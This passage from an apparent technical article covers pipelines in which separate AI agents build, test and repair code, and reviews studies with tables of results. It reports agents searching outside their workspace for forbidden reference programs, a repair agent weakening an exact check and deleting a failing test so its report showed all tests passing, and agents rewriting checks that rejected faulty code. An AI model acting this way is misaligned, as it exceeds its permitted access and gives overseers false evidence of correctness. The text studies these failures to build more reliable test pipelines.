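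The tester had no internet access, so it couldn't download a decompiler, but it could run Python and might have printed the bytecode. Hamdi and colleagues don't report whether any tester did. In preliminary runs with the OpenHands harness, some agents in the same study looked outside their workspace for the benchmark's reference programs, which they weren't supposed to have. A harness could conceal more by running the module in a separate process, so that the tester can send inputs and receive outputs but can't open the file.

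### Pass@3 and Pass^3

Hamdi and colleagues report Pass@3, which estimates the probability that at least one of three attempts is correct, and Pass^3, which estimates the probability that all three are.

With five runs per task, there are ten ways to choose three of them. If *c* of the five programs are correct, the scores for that task are

Pass@3 = 1 − C(5 − *c*, 3)/10

Pass^3 = C(*c*, 3)/10

where C(*a*, 3) is the number of ways to choose three items from *a*, which is zero if *a* is less than three. The overall scores are averages over the 17 tasks.

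| Correct programs out of five | Pass@3 | Pass^3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 60% | 0% |
| 2 | 90% | 0% |
| 3 | 100% | 10% |
| 4 | 100% | 40% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

Pass@3 is informative if someone can generate several programs and reliably pick out a correct one. Pass^3 is the better guide if a team uses whatever the system delivers, and even a single failure lowers it sharply.

### Scores and cost

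Each model's baseline is its single-pass result, for which it wrote the program in one response and could not run it. Claude Opus 5 had the best result of any single agent that could run code, and its SimpleAgent scores are in the last row.

| Configuration | Correct programs out of 85 | Pass@3 | Pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, single pass | 70 | 93.5% | 68.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, single pass | 74 | 93.5% | 79.4% |
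| Astra builds, Fable tests | 79 | 97.6% | 88.8% |
| Fable builds, Astra tests | 75 | 91.8% | 84.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 alone in SimpleAgent | 73 | 96.5% | 77.1% |

Pass@3 and Pass^3 were both the highest in the study when Astra built and Fable tested. When Fable built and Astra tested, the rise in Pass^3 overstates the improvement, because Fable wrote only one more correct program than it had in single responses. Pass^3 rose because Fable solved two tasks five times out of five, up from three and four. Pass@3 fell because it solved one of the hardest tasks once instead of twice.

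Astra gained nine correct programs, even though its tester, Fable, was the weaker test writer. In the study's separate trials of test writing, 82.6% of Astra's tests accepted the correct program and rejected the faulty ones, compared with 49.9% of Fable's. But Astra also started with more avoidable failures. Excluding the two hardest tasks, Astra went from 67 correct programs out of 75 to all 75, and Fable went from 72 to 74.

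The 85 runs with Astra as the builder cost $65.72, or about 77 cents each. Hamdi and colleagues give no figure for the reverse pairing. Opus 5 cost $38.54 in SimpleAgent, or about 45 cents per run, but its price per token is half that of Fable and less than half that of Astra. The pairing may therefore have cost more without using more tokens. Either amount is trivial compared with the cost of a wrong result in a calculation that engineers will rely on.

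### How a tester found two mistakes in one program

One run shows in detail how a tester can help. The task was to compute how a hyperelastic material, which can stretch far and spring back like rubber, deforms under load. Fable was the builder and Astra was the tester. The task included none of the ten helper functions that the reference program uses.

Fable compared its first candidate with a known solution, a uniform deformation in which every part of the body stretches equally. The largest error in the displacements was about 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹, small enough to be rounding error. Astra then tried other loads and other ways of dividing the body into elements, and 7 of its 15 tests failed.

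Astra's feedback led Fable to find a mistake in the tangent, a matrix that predicts how the internal forces change when the body deforms slightly more. This kind of program starts with a guess, calculates how far the forces are from balance, and uses the tangent to improve the guess. If the tangent is wrong, the guesses may improve slowly or never reach balance. Four of the 15 tests still failed after the tangent was corrected.

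Astra added more tests, including one for rigid translation. If the whole boundary of a body moves by the same distance in the same direction, every point inside must do the same. This metamorphic relation can be checked without a reference program. Fable's second candidate failed the test because it put a point inside the body in the wrong place.

Fable traced the error to the derivative of a shape function. Shape functions determine the displacement inside an element from the displacements of its corners. They add up to 1, so their derivatives add up to 0. At the centre of a four-cornered element, for example, the derivatives in one direction are −¼, ¼, ¼ and −¼. If every corner moves 2 mm in the same direction, the program calculates 2 × 0 = 0, which means no stretching.

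If a sign error turned the last derivative into +¼, the sum would be ½ and the program would calculate 2 × ½ = 1, treating a body that has only moved as if it had stretched. The resulting forces would push the inner points out of place. Hamdi and colleagues don't say exactly what was wrong with Fable's derivative, but this test would reveal any error that changes the sum.

Astra had accumulated 27 tests without removing any. The third candidate passed all of them and then passed the benchmark. Violating a general property proves that something is wrong, but satisfying one is only weak evidence that a program is correct, as the study's failed single-agent runs showed.

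The run doesn't show how often such help is needed. Fable had already written a correct program for this task in four of its five single-pass attempts.

### The wrong programs that testers approved

The tester approved the program in all 170 runs, but 16 of the programs were wrong. Fable approved 6 wrong programs out of 85 (7%), and Astra approved 10 out of 85 (12%). Each wrong program had passed every test in the suite when the tester released it, so a user would have had no warning.

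The wrong programs were concentrated in two tasks. Eight came from a task to write the shape functions of the Specht triangle, an element for thin plates, and seven from a task to compute the bending of a plate with these elements and no ready-made code. When the plate task supplied only the shape functions, both pairings solved it in all five runs, so the shape functions were probably the main difficulty in both tasks. Adding a tester barely helped on these tasks, with Astra going from three correct programs out of ten to four, and Fable from two to one.

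Both models had seemed able to test these functions. In the test-writing trials, all the tests they wrote for the Specht triangle accepted the correct program and rejected the benchmark's faulty ones. However, the prompts in those trials described which behaviour each test should check, whereas the testers in the pipeline had to decide this themselves. The builders' mistakes may also have been subtler than the benchmark's. Hamdi and colleagues did not analyse the 16 programs, so the reason is unknown.

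### Did separating the roles cause the improvement?

Hamdi and colleagues call the experiment exploratory, and the higher scores have several possible explanations besides the separate tester. The most obvious is that the builders could run and revise their code, which they couldn't do in the single-pass trials. Neither Astra nor Fable worked alone in SimpleAgent, so there is no direct measurement of how much running and revising code helped them.

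The results for other models suggest that it could matter a great deal. For the six models that did work alone in SimpleAgent, the change in Pass^3 from the single-pass baseline ranged from a loss of 1.7 points to a gain of 39.4. Opus 5 gained 11.2 points, and a gain of that size would account for all of Fable's 5.3-point improvement and more than half of Astra's 20-point one.

The amount of computing also differed. SimpleAgent and the pairings had the same token limit but may not have used the same number of tokens, and a single response uses far fewer. With the pairing's budget, Astra could have written several programs and chosen between them. Its single-pass Pass@3 was 93.5%, so a set of three would usually contain a correct program, though it would still have to be identified.

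Each pairing also combined models from two companies. The tester may have helped because it had a separate conversation and no source code, or because it was a different model from the builder and made different mistakes. A run with Astra in both roles would have helped distinguish these explanations, but Hamdi and colleagues didn't include one.

With only five runs per task, the scores are also sensitive to chance. The pairing of Astra and Fable solved the Specht task once. Had that run failed, the pair's Pass@3 would have been 94.1%, below the 96.5% of Opus 5 alone. Its 10-point lead over the best single agent on Pass^3 is more robust. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on a benchmark of real software repairs and found that a score based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they used. Failures on the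 same 17 tasks also shaped the pipeline's design, so new tasks would test it more fairly.

A set of comparisons with equal budgets could separate most of these effects.

| Builder | Tester | What a comparison with the row above would measure |
|---|---|---|
| Astra, running and revising its code alone | None | |
| Astra | Astra, in a separate conversation and with the source | The effect of a separate tester |
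| Astra | Astra, in a separate conversation and without the source | The effect of hiding the source |
| Astra | Fable, in a separate conversation and without the source | The effect of using a different model |

Hamdi and colleagues recommend comparing separate agents with a single agent on the same computing budget. The survey *LLM-Based Test Generation* also recommends matching budgets, and adds two alternatives to the comparison: generating several programs and selecting one, and checking the program with fixed rules. *TeamBench* (2026), a benchmark for teams of agents, includes a version of this control. It runs the planner, builder and tester in separate containers, each with only the files and tools its role needs, then removes the planner or the tester to measure what that role contributes.

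## Passing failures to a fixer and checking the repair

A tester can prove that a program is wrong without knowing why. If a retried payment creates two transactions, the service may be ignoring the payment key, storing it in the wrong place or saving a single payment twice. These faults look identical from outside but need different changes, so the fixer has to read the source.

Reading the source is less risky for the fixer than for the tester. Faulty source misleads a tester that takes its expected results from the code, but the fixer gets the expected result with the failure report and only has to make the code produce it. The greater danger is that the fixer changes the tests instead of the program.

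### Who should make the repair

| Who repairs | Advantage | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Builder | Already knows the code and the reasons behind it | May keep the misreading that caused the fault |
| Separate fixer | Reads the code without the builder's assumptions | Has to learn the code first, and may undo something deliberate |
| Tester | Already understands the failure | Ends up judging its own change |

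Sion and April forbid testers to make repairs because of the risk in the last row. Suppose a tester wrongly believes that the payment service should return an error on a retry. If another agent has to make the repair, that agent may check the report against the specification and object. A tester that makes its own repairs would change the correct service to return an error, rerun its test and approve the result, so the code and the test would share the same misreading. The tester would also have read the source, so it might base later tests on what the code does instead of what the specification requires.

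Suggesting a cause is a smaller step. In the hyperelasticity run, the tester's feedback helped the builder find two mistakes. Sion and April rule out suggested fixes too, but their experiment couldn't show whether the restriction helps, because their builder's programs had no faults to repair. A fixer that has read the code can reject a bad suggestion. A reasonable compromise is for the tester to describe patterns in the failures and the fixer to decide what to change.

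### What a failure report should contain

Sion and April ask for a minimal counterexample, meaning one with every unnecessary step removed. Suppose a randomly generated test sends 40 requests to the payment service before a duplicate transaction appears. The tester can delete requests and rerun the test until only those that cause the failure remain. For the fault that ties payment keys to a login session, the report might look like this.

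| Part of the report | Example |
|---|---|
| Version | The identifier of the exact build |
| Starting state | One customer with no transactions |
| Actions | Pay €5 with key K and drop the reply, log out and in, pay €5 again with key K |
| Expected result | One transaction |
| Observed result | Two transactions, in five attempts out of five |
| Requirement | Retrying a payment never creates a second transaction |
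| Nearest passing case | The same actions without logging out |

The nearest passing case helps because it points the fixer to the login session without identifying a line of code. Sion and April's tester withholds the test code, the general property the test checks and any proposed fix.

*ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one agent writes a test for a reported bug and another repairs the code. The repair agent receives the names of the failed tests, the command that ran them and up to 6,000 characters of output. It doesn't receive the test's source, although error messages can reveal individual lines.

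Exact output can help a fixer that is looking in the wrong place. In one of these repairs, to the documentation tool Sphinx, the agent first edited an unrelated parser. The correct output was `name (dict(str, str))`, but the program produced `str) name (dict(str,)`. This showed that the program was cutting the type in two, and the agent moved to the parser responsible. Its final patch solved the problem but still included the unnecessary edit to the other parser.

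### Six steps from failure to repair

An agent that plans a long repair freely may skip reproducing the bug, investigate the same place twice or change code it hasn't understood. In *Kozuchi Agent*, Bahrami, Kimura and colleagues (2026) describe these problems at the technology company Fujitsu and address them with a fixed sequence of phases. Each phase ends in success or an explicit decision to give up, and the agent passes its evidence to the next phase in writing. The researchers didn't remove phases to measure their effect, so the case for this order rests mainly on experience.

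In a builder–tester pipeline, the tester has already written the failing test. Six steps remain.

1. **Reproduce the failure.** The fixer repeats the reported actions on the same version from a clean start. Without a reproducible failure, it can't tell whether a change has helped.
2. **Decide what is at fault.** The cause may be the artefact, the test, the specification or the environment.
3. **Locate the cause.** Kozuchi Agent can record which lines run and what values they produce, then follow the calls that led to the suspect code. In the payment service, this would reveal that the second login starts with an empty table of keys.
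4. **Change the source.** The fixer moves the keys from the login session to the customer's account. It leaves the tests alone.
5. **Rerun the tests.** The tester runs the failed test first, because it gives a quick answer, and then the whole retained suite.
6. **Check the version.** The harness confirms that the version it will deliver is the one that passed.

The second step prevents much wasted work, because a failing test is not always evidence of faulty code.

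| At fault | Typical sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Artefact | The behaviour contradicts a clear requirement | The fixer changes the source |
| Test | The expected result doesn't follow from the specification | The tester proposes a correction and a person approves it |
| Specification | The requirement allows more than one reading | A person decides what it means |
| Environment | The service never started, or a library is missing | The harness repairs the environment and runs the test again |

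Tao and colleagues treat a crash as a failure of the program if the program's own code caused it. An error caused by a missing library or broken test server doesn't show whether the repair worked, so the type of error alone isn't enough to judge the repair.

The sixth step is hard because the fixer's workspace may contain a new file that never reaches the delivered version. ExecCritic's harness therefore starts every check from a clean copy of the original code and applies the complete set of source changes, which the final submission must also contain. For a compiled artefact, a harness can compute a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the file, when the tests pass and compare it with the hash of the file it releases.

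### Adding runtime probes to a test result

A failed test shows the fixer a symptom, but the mistake that caused it may have happened much earlier. *TraceCoder* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses three agents to look for the mistake and repair it. The first adds print statements, called probes, that record values and decisions while the program runs. The second compares this record with the task description and plans a repair. The third makes the repair in a copy of the code that has no probes.

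In the worked example, a function should return only the positive numbers in a list. Given 0, 1 and −1, it returns 0 and 1 instead of just 1. The probes print a line for each number, and the line for 0 shows that the condition 0 ≥ 0 was true and the program kept the number. Zero isn't positive, so the condition should use > instead of ≥. A good model could find this mistake by reading the one-line function. Probes should help more when a wrong value passes through several functions before it reaches the output.

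Probes could change what a program does. To check, Huang and colleagues added them to 382 programs that had passed their tests, and 381 still passed. They then measured how much each part of TraceCoder contributed by removing it. The results below are for Gemini 2.5 Flash on BigCodeBench.

| Configuration | Programs that passed |
|---|---|
| Full system | 89.04% |
| Without the record of failed attempts | 86.75% |
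| Without returning to an earlier version after a setback | 84.55% |
| Without probes | 78.51% |
| Without probes or the analysis agent | 75.09% |
| Without any repair | 53.77% |

Repairs based on ordinary test failures alone raised the score by 21 points, from 53.77% to 75.09%. Removing only the probes from the full system lowered the score by 10.5 points. However, the same tests guided the repairs and scored the programs, so these gains may be smaller on held-out tests.

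### Repairing the code or starting again

TraceCoder also did better than repeated fresh attempts. It solved 82% of tasks that required a whole class of related functions, while six independent attempts produced at least one correct solution for 54%. Increasing the number of attempts to 15, which used roughly as many tokens as TraceCoder, raised that to only 58%.

*Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?* (Jha, 2026) found the opposite with a narrower kind of repair. It tested three open models on small programming tasks. A standard formula identified suspicious lines from the test results, scoring lines higher if failing tests ran them and passing tests didn't. The model then rewrote only those lines. On 177 faulty programs, 4.4% of these repairs succeeded, compared with 10.1% of fresh attempts. In almost half of the repairs, the model wrote the removed lines again.

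The difference probably comes from the information the fixer has and the code it may change. Jha's models were given the code around the gap but no description of the failure, while TraceCoder supplied a trace and a diagnosis and let the agent edit elsewhere. Starting again is also practical for one function but not for a large application in which almost everything works. For an isolated function, a fixer that has made no progress after a few rounds should probably start again.

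Both approaches depend on the tests detecting the fault. Of the 488 faulty programs in Jha's main experiment, 212 passed every public test, so a repair loop using only those tests would never have started on them.

### ExecCritic and the quality of the test

Tao and colleagues measured how much repair depends on good tests. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. A problem counts as solved if the repair passes hidden tests of both the reported behaviour and behaviour that already worked.

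The Test agent sees the problem description and the original repository, but not the proposed repair. It can read the faulty source, so it isn't a black-box tester, but it can't tailor its test to the repair. It has up to five attempts to write a test that runs properly and fails on the original code, and the harness then freezes the test.

The Repair agent writes its first patch from the same description and repository. If the patch fails the frozen test, the agent receives the test output and can revise the patch up to five times. The repair ends when a patch passes. The agent can also submit a failing patch if it judges that the test is wrong. After the fifth revision, the harness submits the latest patch even if it fails.

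A test can also fail on the original code because it requires the wrong behaviour. The researchers therefore ran the tests on the project's actual repair afterwards, without giving either agent the result. Qwen3.5-35B, a fairly small open model, wrote a test that failed before this repair and passed after it for only 22.2% of the problems. The stronger GPT-5.6 Sol did so for 87.8%.

The table gives the share of problems solved when Qwen made the repairs.

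| Source of the frozen test | Untrained Repair agent | Trained Repair agent |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 61.2% | 68.3% |
| Untrained Qwen | 57.3% | 64.6% |
| Trained Qwen | 64.1% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.3% | 73.5% |
| The project's own hidden test | 69.4% | 77.6% |

Letting a fixer disagree with a test is a poor substitute for a good test. Weak tests made the results worse than having no tests, even though the Repair agent's prompt included a warning that the test might be wrong and an instruction to compare the output with the original problem.

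Training raised the Test agent's success rate from 22.2% to 62.2%. The agent first imitated a stronger model, then received rewards for tests that accepted correct patches and rejected faulty ones. The Repair agent's rewards gave it little incentive to satisfy the visible check alone. It received 1.5 for solving a problem on the first attempt, 1.0 for solving it after revision, and 0.2 for passing the visible check but failing the full evaluation.

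The trained pair scored 11.4 points higher than the untrained Repair agent without tests. Training the Repair agent accounts for 7.1 of those points, and feedback from the trained Test agent accounts for the other 4.3. The pair also used more computing, and Tao and colleagues didn't compare it with a single agent given the same amount. The experiment is better evidence that test quality matters than that separate agents help.

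A single test can also leave some of the reported behaviour unchecked. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol's own tests raised its score by 0.7 points, while hidden tests used as feedback raised it by 11.8. The median SWE-bench Pro problem has three hidden tests of the reported behaviour, compared with one in SWE-bench Verified, so a test of a single behaviour may have missed the others.

### An empty list in Django

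In issue 14765 of Django, a framework for building websites, a frozen test worked as intended. Part of Django takes an argument called `real_apps`, which should be a set (a Python collection without duplicates). The repair had to make the program raise an error if `real_apps` was another type, such as a list.

The Repair agent's first patch checked the type after the condition `if real_apps:`. Python treats an empty list as false, so the program skipped the check when the list was empty. The revised condition, `if real_apps is not None:`, skips the check only when the caller supplies no value.

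| Value of `real_apps` | Correct behaviour | First patch | Revised patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No value (`None`) | Accept | Accepts | Accepts |
| A set | Accept | Accepts | Accepts |
| A list with one item | Raise an error | Raises an error | Raises an error |
| An empty list | Raise an error | Accepts | Raises an error |

The Test agent's frozen test used an empty list as input and expected an error. The first patch failed this test, and the revised patch passed it. If the Repair agent had written its own test with a non-empty list, the faulty patch would have passed.

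### Repairs that pass but are still wrong

A fixer can satisfy the reported example without correcting the general behaviour. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives results from before and after repeated revision for patches that passed generated tests. A separate evaluation, withheld from the repair process, then checked the patches.

| | Passed the generated tests | Also passed the withheld evaluation |
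|---|---|---|
| First set, before revision | 229 | 179 |
| First set, after revision | 251 | 187 |
| Second set, before revision | 176 | 118 |
| Second set, after revision | 198 | 127 |

Across both sets, revision raised the number of patches that passed the generated tests by 44, but only 17 more passed the withheld evaluation, so the visible results overstated the progress. Wu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which novice programmers also wrote patches that fitted the tests too closely. Testing the same guarantee with new inputs in every round helps to expose such patches.

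A repair can also break behaviour that used to work. In another of Tao and colleagues' cases, Django mishandled the logical operation XOR, which should be true when an odd number of conditions are true. The first patch corrected the formula but made the query code call itself until Python stopped it. The patch failed all six hidden tests of existing behaviour. The frozen test happened to catch the problem because the reported case crashed too. A milder side effect might have left that case working, and then only the wider suite would have caught it.

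Large changes deserve particular suspicion. Bahrami and colleagues report that Kozuchi Agent solved 81.7% of problems when its patch changed one to four lines, but 41.7% when it changed more than 100. Difficult problems often need larger patches, so patch size may not be the cause of the lower success rate. Still, a long patch for a short counterexample is a good reason to look for unrelated edits.

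### A repair agent that could change its tests

*Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (Lee, 2026) describes a system in which tests weren't frozen. Agents wrote and ran browser tests for a prototype of a large business application, and when a test failed, another agent revised the test instead of the application. Revising the test makes sense if it broke because a button moved, but the agent couldn't reliably tell such cases from real faults.

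Lee analysed 300 consecutive reports covering ten groups of test scenarios. Seven groups eventually passed, but two of them passed because the agent had weakened the tests. In one, the agent replaced a check that a value was exactly 5 with one that would accept almost any non-zero value. In the other, it deleted the failing test on the seventh retry, and the final report showed that all the remaining tests had passed. Excluding these two groups, five of the ten succeeded.

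Another group produced 113 reports in a row without a runnable test. The planning agent proposed sensible scenarios, but the coding agent's replies contained no code that the system could extract. Retrying couldn't help because the system didn't distinguish this problem from an ordinary test failure. Page-loading and other environment timeouts also appeared in 40% of the 300 reports.

The percentages come from one system, and Lee alone classified the results, so they may not apply elsewhere. Still, the case shows why a pass rate is meaningless if the agent trying to raise it can also remove tests. Lee recommends human approval for any change that weakens a check or reduces the number of tests.

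Freezing the suite can also block a correct repair if a test is wrong. Some systems avoid this by revising their tests during the repair, but a later pass may then mean less than an earlier failure because the tests have changed. A pipeline can instead keep the suite frozen and let the fixer challenge a test by citing the specification. If a person agrees that the test is wrong, the tester replaces it, records the change and reruns the suite.

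### When to stop and ask a person

Repair loops need a limit because an agent can alternate between wrong versions indefinitely. TraceCoder keeps the version that has passed the most tests and returns to it after a setback. It also records failed attempts so the agent can avoid repeating them, and it stops after several rounds without improvement. However, if progress is measured only by the number of tests passed, a version that fixes two minor display faults but breaks payments would count as progress. A failed test of a critical requirement should therefore be enough to block a version, however many other tests it passes.

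Sion and April allow three repair rounds and ExecCritic allows five. Lee suggests six or seven because every group that eventually passed had done so by the seventh retry. There is little evidence for any of these limits, so a team should set its own based on how much a round costs and how often later rounds succeed.

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| The whole suite passes on the version for delivery | Stop repairing and pass the results to whoever decides on the release |
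| The same failure returns, or two rounds bring no improvement | Go back to the best version and try a different approach once |
| The test can't run | Repair the environment without changing the source |
| The fixer disputes a test, or the requirement is ambiguous | Ask a person to decide from the specification |
| The fixer reaches the limit | Report the requirement as violated and hand the problem to a person |

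ExecCritic submits its latest patch when it reaches the limit, which is reasonable in a benchmark where every problem needs an answer. In a real product, the latest version may still contain the fault or be worse than an earlier one. Sion and April instead report the guarantee as violated.

An agent that stops should also state why. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) proposes a limit for each stage of a task, after which the agent declines to answer and names the stage that failed. In a small pilot with ten questions that each required several searches, agents without checks answered none and ran until they hit an external limit. With checks, they answered eight and declined the other two. The pilot used a small model and included no programming tasks, but a person who takes over a failed repair needs similar information: the counterexample, the changes already tried, and whether the remaining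 doubt concerns the code, the test, the specification or the environment.

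## Measuring what the tester catches and what it wrongly rejects

A tester may approve a faulty program because it wrote tests that almost any program would pass, or reject a correct one because it misread the specification. To find out how far to trust its verdicts, a team can try the tester on programs whose faults the team already knows.

### Seeded faults and a correct reference

The team needs a reference program that it trusts to be correct and several copies of it, each with one seeded fault (a bug inserted on purpose). The tester writes its tests without knowing the faults. The team first runs the tests on the reference program, where any failure is a false alarm. It sets aside the tests that failed and runs the rest on each faulty copy. A fault counts as detected if at least one test fails on the copy that contains it.

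detection rate = detected faults / seeded faults

false-alarm rate = tests that fail on the reference / all tests

Suppose a tester writes 50 tests for the payment service, and the team has 20 faulty copies of it. Two tests fail on the correct reference copy, so the false-alarm rate is 2/50 = 4%. The other 48 tests detect 17 of the 20 faulty copies, a detection rate of 85%. Keeping the two bad tests could have raised the detection rate to 100%, because a test that rejects the correct copy will usually reject the faulty ones too.

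A new product has no correct reference yet, so a team would have to measure its tester on earlier projects or on small programs written for the purpose.

Mutants can serve as seeded faults too, because software can generate them in large numbers. Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, define the mutation score as the percentage of these mutants that a test suite can distinguish from the original program. Some mutants behave exactly like the original. If a function returns *a* when *a* > *b* and *b* otherwise, changing > to ≥ makes no difference, because it only affects the case where *a* and *b* are equal. No test can catch such a mutant, so a fair score leaves it out. If 8 of 100 mutants are equivalent to the original and the tests catch 80 of the rest, the score is 80/92, or 87%.

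Mutants are an imperfect substitute for real bugs. Just et al. compared them with 357 real faults in five Java programs. For 73% of the faults, tests that caught certain mutants also caught the real fault. Another 10% would have needed new or stronger kinds of mutant, and the remaining 17% had no counterpart among the mutants.

*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) found that language models whose test suites had higher mutation scores also tended to catch more real bugs (a correlation of 0.86). But the score was a poor guide to which of a single model's suites were better. Mutation scoring also requires the tests to pass on the original program, which excludes any test that exposes a bug already in it.

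### Why a fault can survive every test

In *Discriminating Fixture Coverage in Agent-Infrastructure Verification Suites*, Xu and Tao (2026) tested software that rebuilds a chat window from messages that can arrive twice or out of order. Their 11 checks passed on a correct version and caught a version with six defects, which is the usual evidence that a test suite works. But when they removed only the code that ignores repeated messages, all 11 checks still passed, because a second mechanism that rejects messages with old sequence numbers hid the fault.

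They added a check for this fault and froze the suite. A reader who hadn't seen the test inputs then specified ten new faults, and the suite caught five. Three of the others didn't change what the program did on any test input, so a stricter oracle couldn't have caught them. One of these ignored capitalisation when comparing session names, but no test used two names that differed only in capitalisation. The last two damaged the program's internal records without changing anything the suite checked.

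Five new inputs, checked with the existing oracles, exposed all five remaining faults. Xu and Tao designed the inputs for those faults, so this doesn't show how well the improved suite would detect other faults.

### How a few false alarms block a release

A release gate usually requires every test to pass, so in the payment example the two bad tests would block a correct program every time, even though 96% of the tests are sound. If each test independently has the same probability *f* of raising a false alarm, a suite of *n* tests blocks a correct program with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

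| False-alarm rate per test | 10 tests | 50 tests | 100 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 22% | 39% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 63% |
| 2% | 18% | 64% | 87% |

In practice one misreading often produces several bad tests in the same suite, so somewhat fewer suites would contain any.

Even a fairly accurate gate can be wrong most of the times it blocks a build. Suppose 40 of 1,000 builds are faulty, and the gate stops 95% of the faulty builds and 10% of the correct ones. It stops 38 faulty builds and 96 correct ones, so 72% of its blocks are wrong. People then stop paying attention to the blocks. Google reported on its testing blog in 2016 that 84% of the switches from pass to fail in its test results involved a flaky test, meaning one that can pass or fail on the same code. It also reported that engineers commonly ignored real failures in flaky tests.

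False alarms do less harm if they only prompt a question. In *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a system at Meta generated tests that failed on proposed code changes. The researchers asked engineers about 41 of these failures. Eight were real bugs, 4 of which would have caused serious failures in production. The other 33 questions were unnecessary, but engineers needed only a few minutes to dismiss each one. In an automated pipeline, those false alarms would have started repairs of correct code.

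### The experiment by Sion and April

In October 2026, Sion and April published the most direct comparison so far between a builder's own tests and a separate tester's. They registered the models, the budgets and two hypotheses before the main runs, so they could not choose a favourable analysis afterwards.

The researchers used three small Python services with ten requirements each. They wrote the first, for documents and payments, themselves and seeded it with 14 faults. Mistral Medium 3.5 wrote a room-booking service with 17 faults, and Qwen 3.7-Plus wrote an equipment-loan service with 15. Each of the 46 faults was a small edit to a correct reference program, and the edited program passed a few visible tests but failed a hidden suite.

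In each of five runs per service, Claude Sonnet 5.5 built the program from the specification and the visible tests. It also wrote its own tests and had up to five rounds to revise its work. The experiment then compared five sources of tests:

- the builder itself
- a fresh tester that received the specification but not the source
- a fresh tester that received both
- a tester that wrote and froze tests without the source, then read it and added more
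- the same two-phase tester, but with GPT-5.5 instead of Claude Sonnet 5.5

The testers that read the source code also received mutants that their tests had missed. The table shows the percentage of seeded faults that each source of tests detected and the median number of tokens used per run, excluding the building phase.

| Source of tests | Documents and payments | Room booking | Equipment loans | All | Extra tokens |
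|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | 77.1% | 84.7% | 93.3% | 85.1% | None |
| Tester without source | 84.3% | 94.1% | 93.3% | 90.6% | 67,400 |
| Tester with source | 91.4% | 96.5% | 93.3% | 93.7% | 76,400 |
| Two-phase tester | 92.9% | 100.0% | 93.3% | 95.4% | 125,900 |
| Two-phase tester, GPT-5.5 | 72.9% | 91.8% | 90.7% | 85.1% | 69,800 |

The first hypothesis was that the two-phase Claude tester would detect more faults than the builder's tests. For each fault, Sion and April averaged detection over the five runs and compared the two sides. They tied on 34 faults. Of the other 12, the tester did better on 11 and the builder on one. If the two were equally good, each of the 12 would be like a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would occur with probability 2 × (12 + 1)/2¹², or about 0.6%. The result also holds without the faults that Sion and April designed. On the two services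 written by other models, the tester did better on seven faults and the builder on none.

The second hypothesis was that changing the tester's provider would affect detection, in either direction. Switching from Claude to GPT-5.5 made detection worse. Claude did better on 13 faults, GPT-5.5 on none, and they tied on 33 (*p* = 0.0005, corrected for testing two hypotheses).

The builder's tests missed both the login-session fault in payment keys and the matching fault in page markers in every run. The two-phase Claude tester had ten opportunities across the two faults and caught six.

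Mutation scores would not have revealed this weakness. The builder's tests had a median mutation score of 95.2%, far above their detection rate for seeded faults. GPT-5.5's tests scored 96.6% but detected no more seeded faults overall than the builder's. A mutation that changes a single operator often breaks something obvious, whereas the seeded faults had to go undetected by the visible tests.

### Why seeing the source did no harm

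The tester with the source did slightly better than the one without it. Faulty source can mislead a test writer, but all 15 programs the builder wrote were correct, so a tester that copied its expected results from the code would have copied correct ones. The testers read the builder's programs, while Sion and April seeded the faults in separate copies of the reference.

Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2026) made the comparison that this experiment lacks in *SpecGuardBench*. They asked four coding agents to write checks for 100 requirements from real Python projects, once after showing them a correct program and once after showing them a program that violated the requirement. In both cases, they told the agents to treat the specification as the standard.

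| Agent | Violations detected, correct program in view | Violations detected, faulty program in view | Correct program rejected, correct program in view | Correct program rejected, faulty program in view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 78% | 4% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66% | 33% | 4% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70% | 67% | 15% | 41% |
| GLM-5.3 | 75% | 44% | 0% | 12% |

When their checks rejected the faulty program, Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 usually treated the checks as wrong and changed them. GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek usually attributed the failure to the program, but they also added requirements that weren't in the specification. Source access in the experiment by Sion and April was therefore an advantage only when the code was correct.

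### A test runner that failed valid tests

After the runs, Sion and April discovered that their test harness had been marking valid tests as failed. Programmers often write one test function and a list of inputs for it. For example, a function that tests whether the service rejects invalid payments might take the amount as an argument and run with 0, −1 and −500. The standard Python testing tool, pytest, calls the function once with each value. Sion and April's harness called every test function without passing any arguments, so these tests crashed before they reached the program, and the harness recorded each crash as a failed test.

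A builder exposed the mistake during a booking run. It received several of these failures as counterexamples, replied that the harness had called the test functions "without their arguments", and left its program unchanged. The rules allowed a builder to dispute a counterexample that contradicted the specification.

The defect accounted for 282 of the 323 tests that Sion and April had counted as invalid. They reran the existing tests correctly, without calling any model again, which slightly strengthened their conclusions. The two-phase Claude tester now did better than the builder on 11 faults and worse on none. Because they made this correction after seeing the results, they report it as exploratory.

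A harness can avoid the problem by recording three outcomes: passed, failed and could not run. If a known correct program exists, the harness can also run each new test on that program before using the test.

### Blocked releases before and after the correction

The correction greatly reduced the false-alarm rate. All 15 programs were correct, so every release the gate blocked was blocked by mistake. The correction also reduced the number of blocked releases, but not to zero.

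| Tester | False alarms as first measured | Genuine false alarms | Releases blocked at first, out of 15 | Blocked after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without source | 11.4% | 1.9% | 13 | 6 |
| With source | 10.8% | 1.0% | 11 | 6 |
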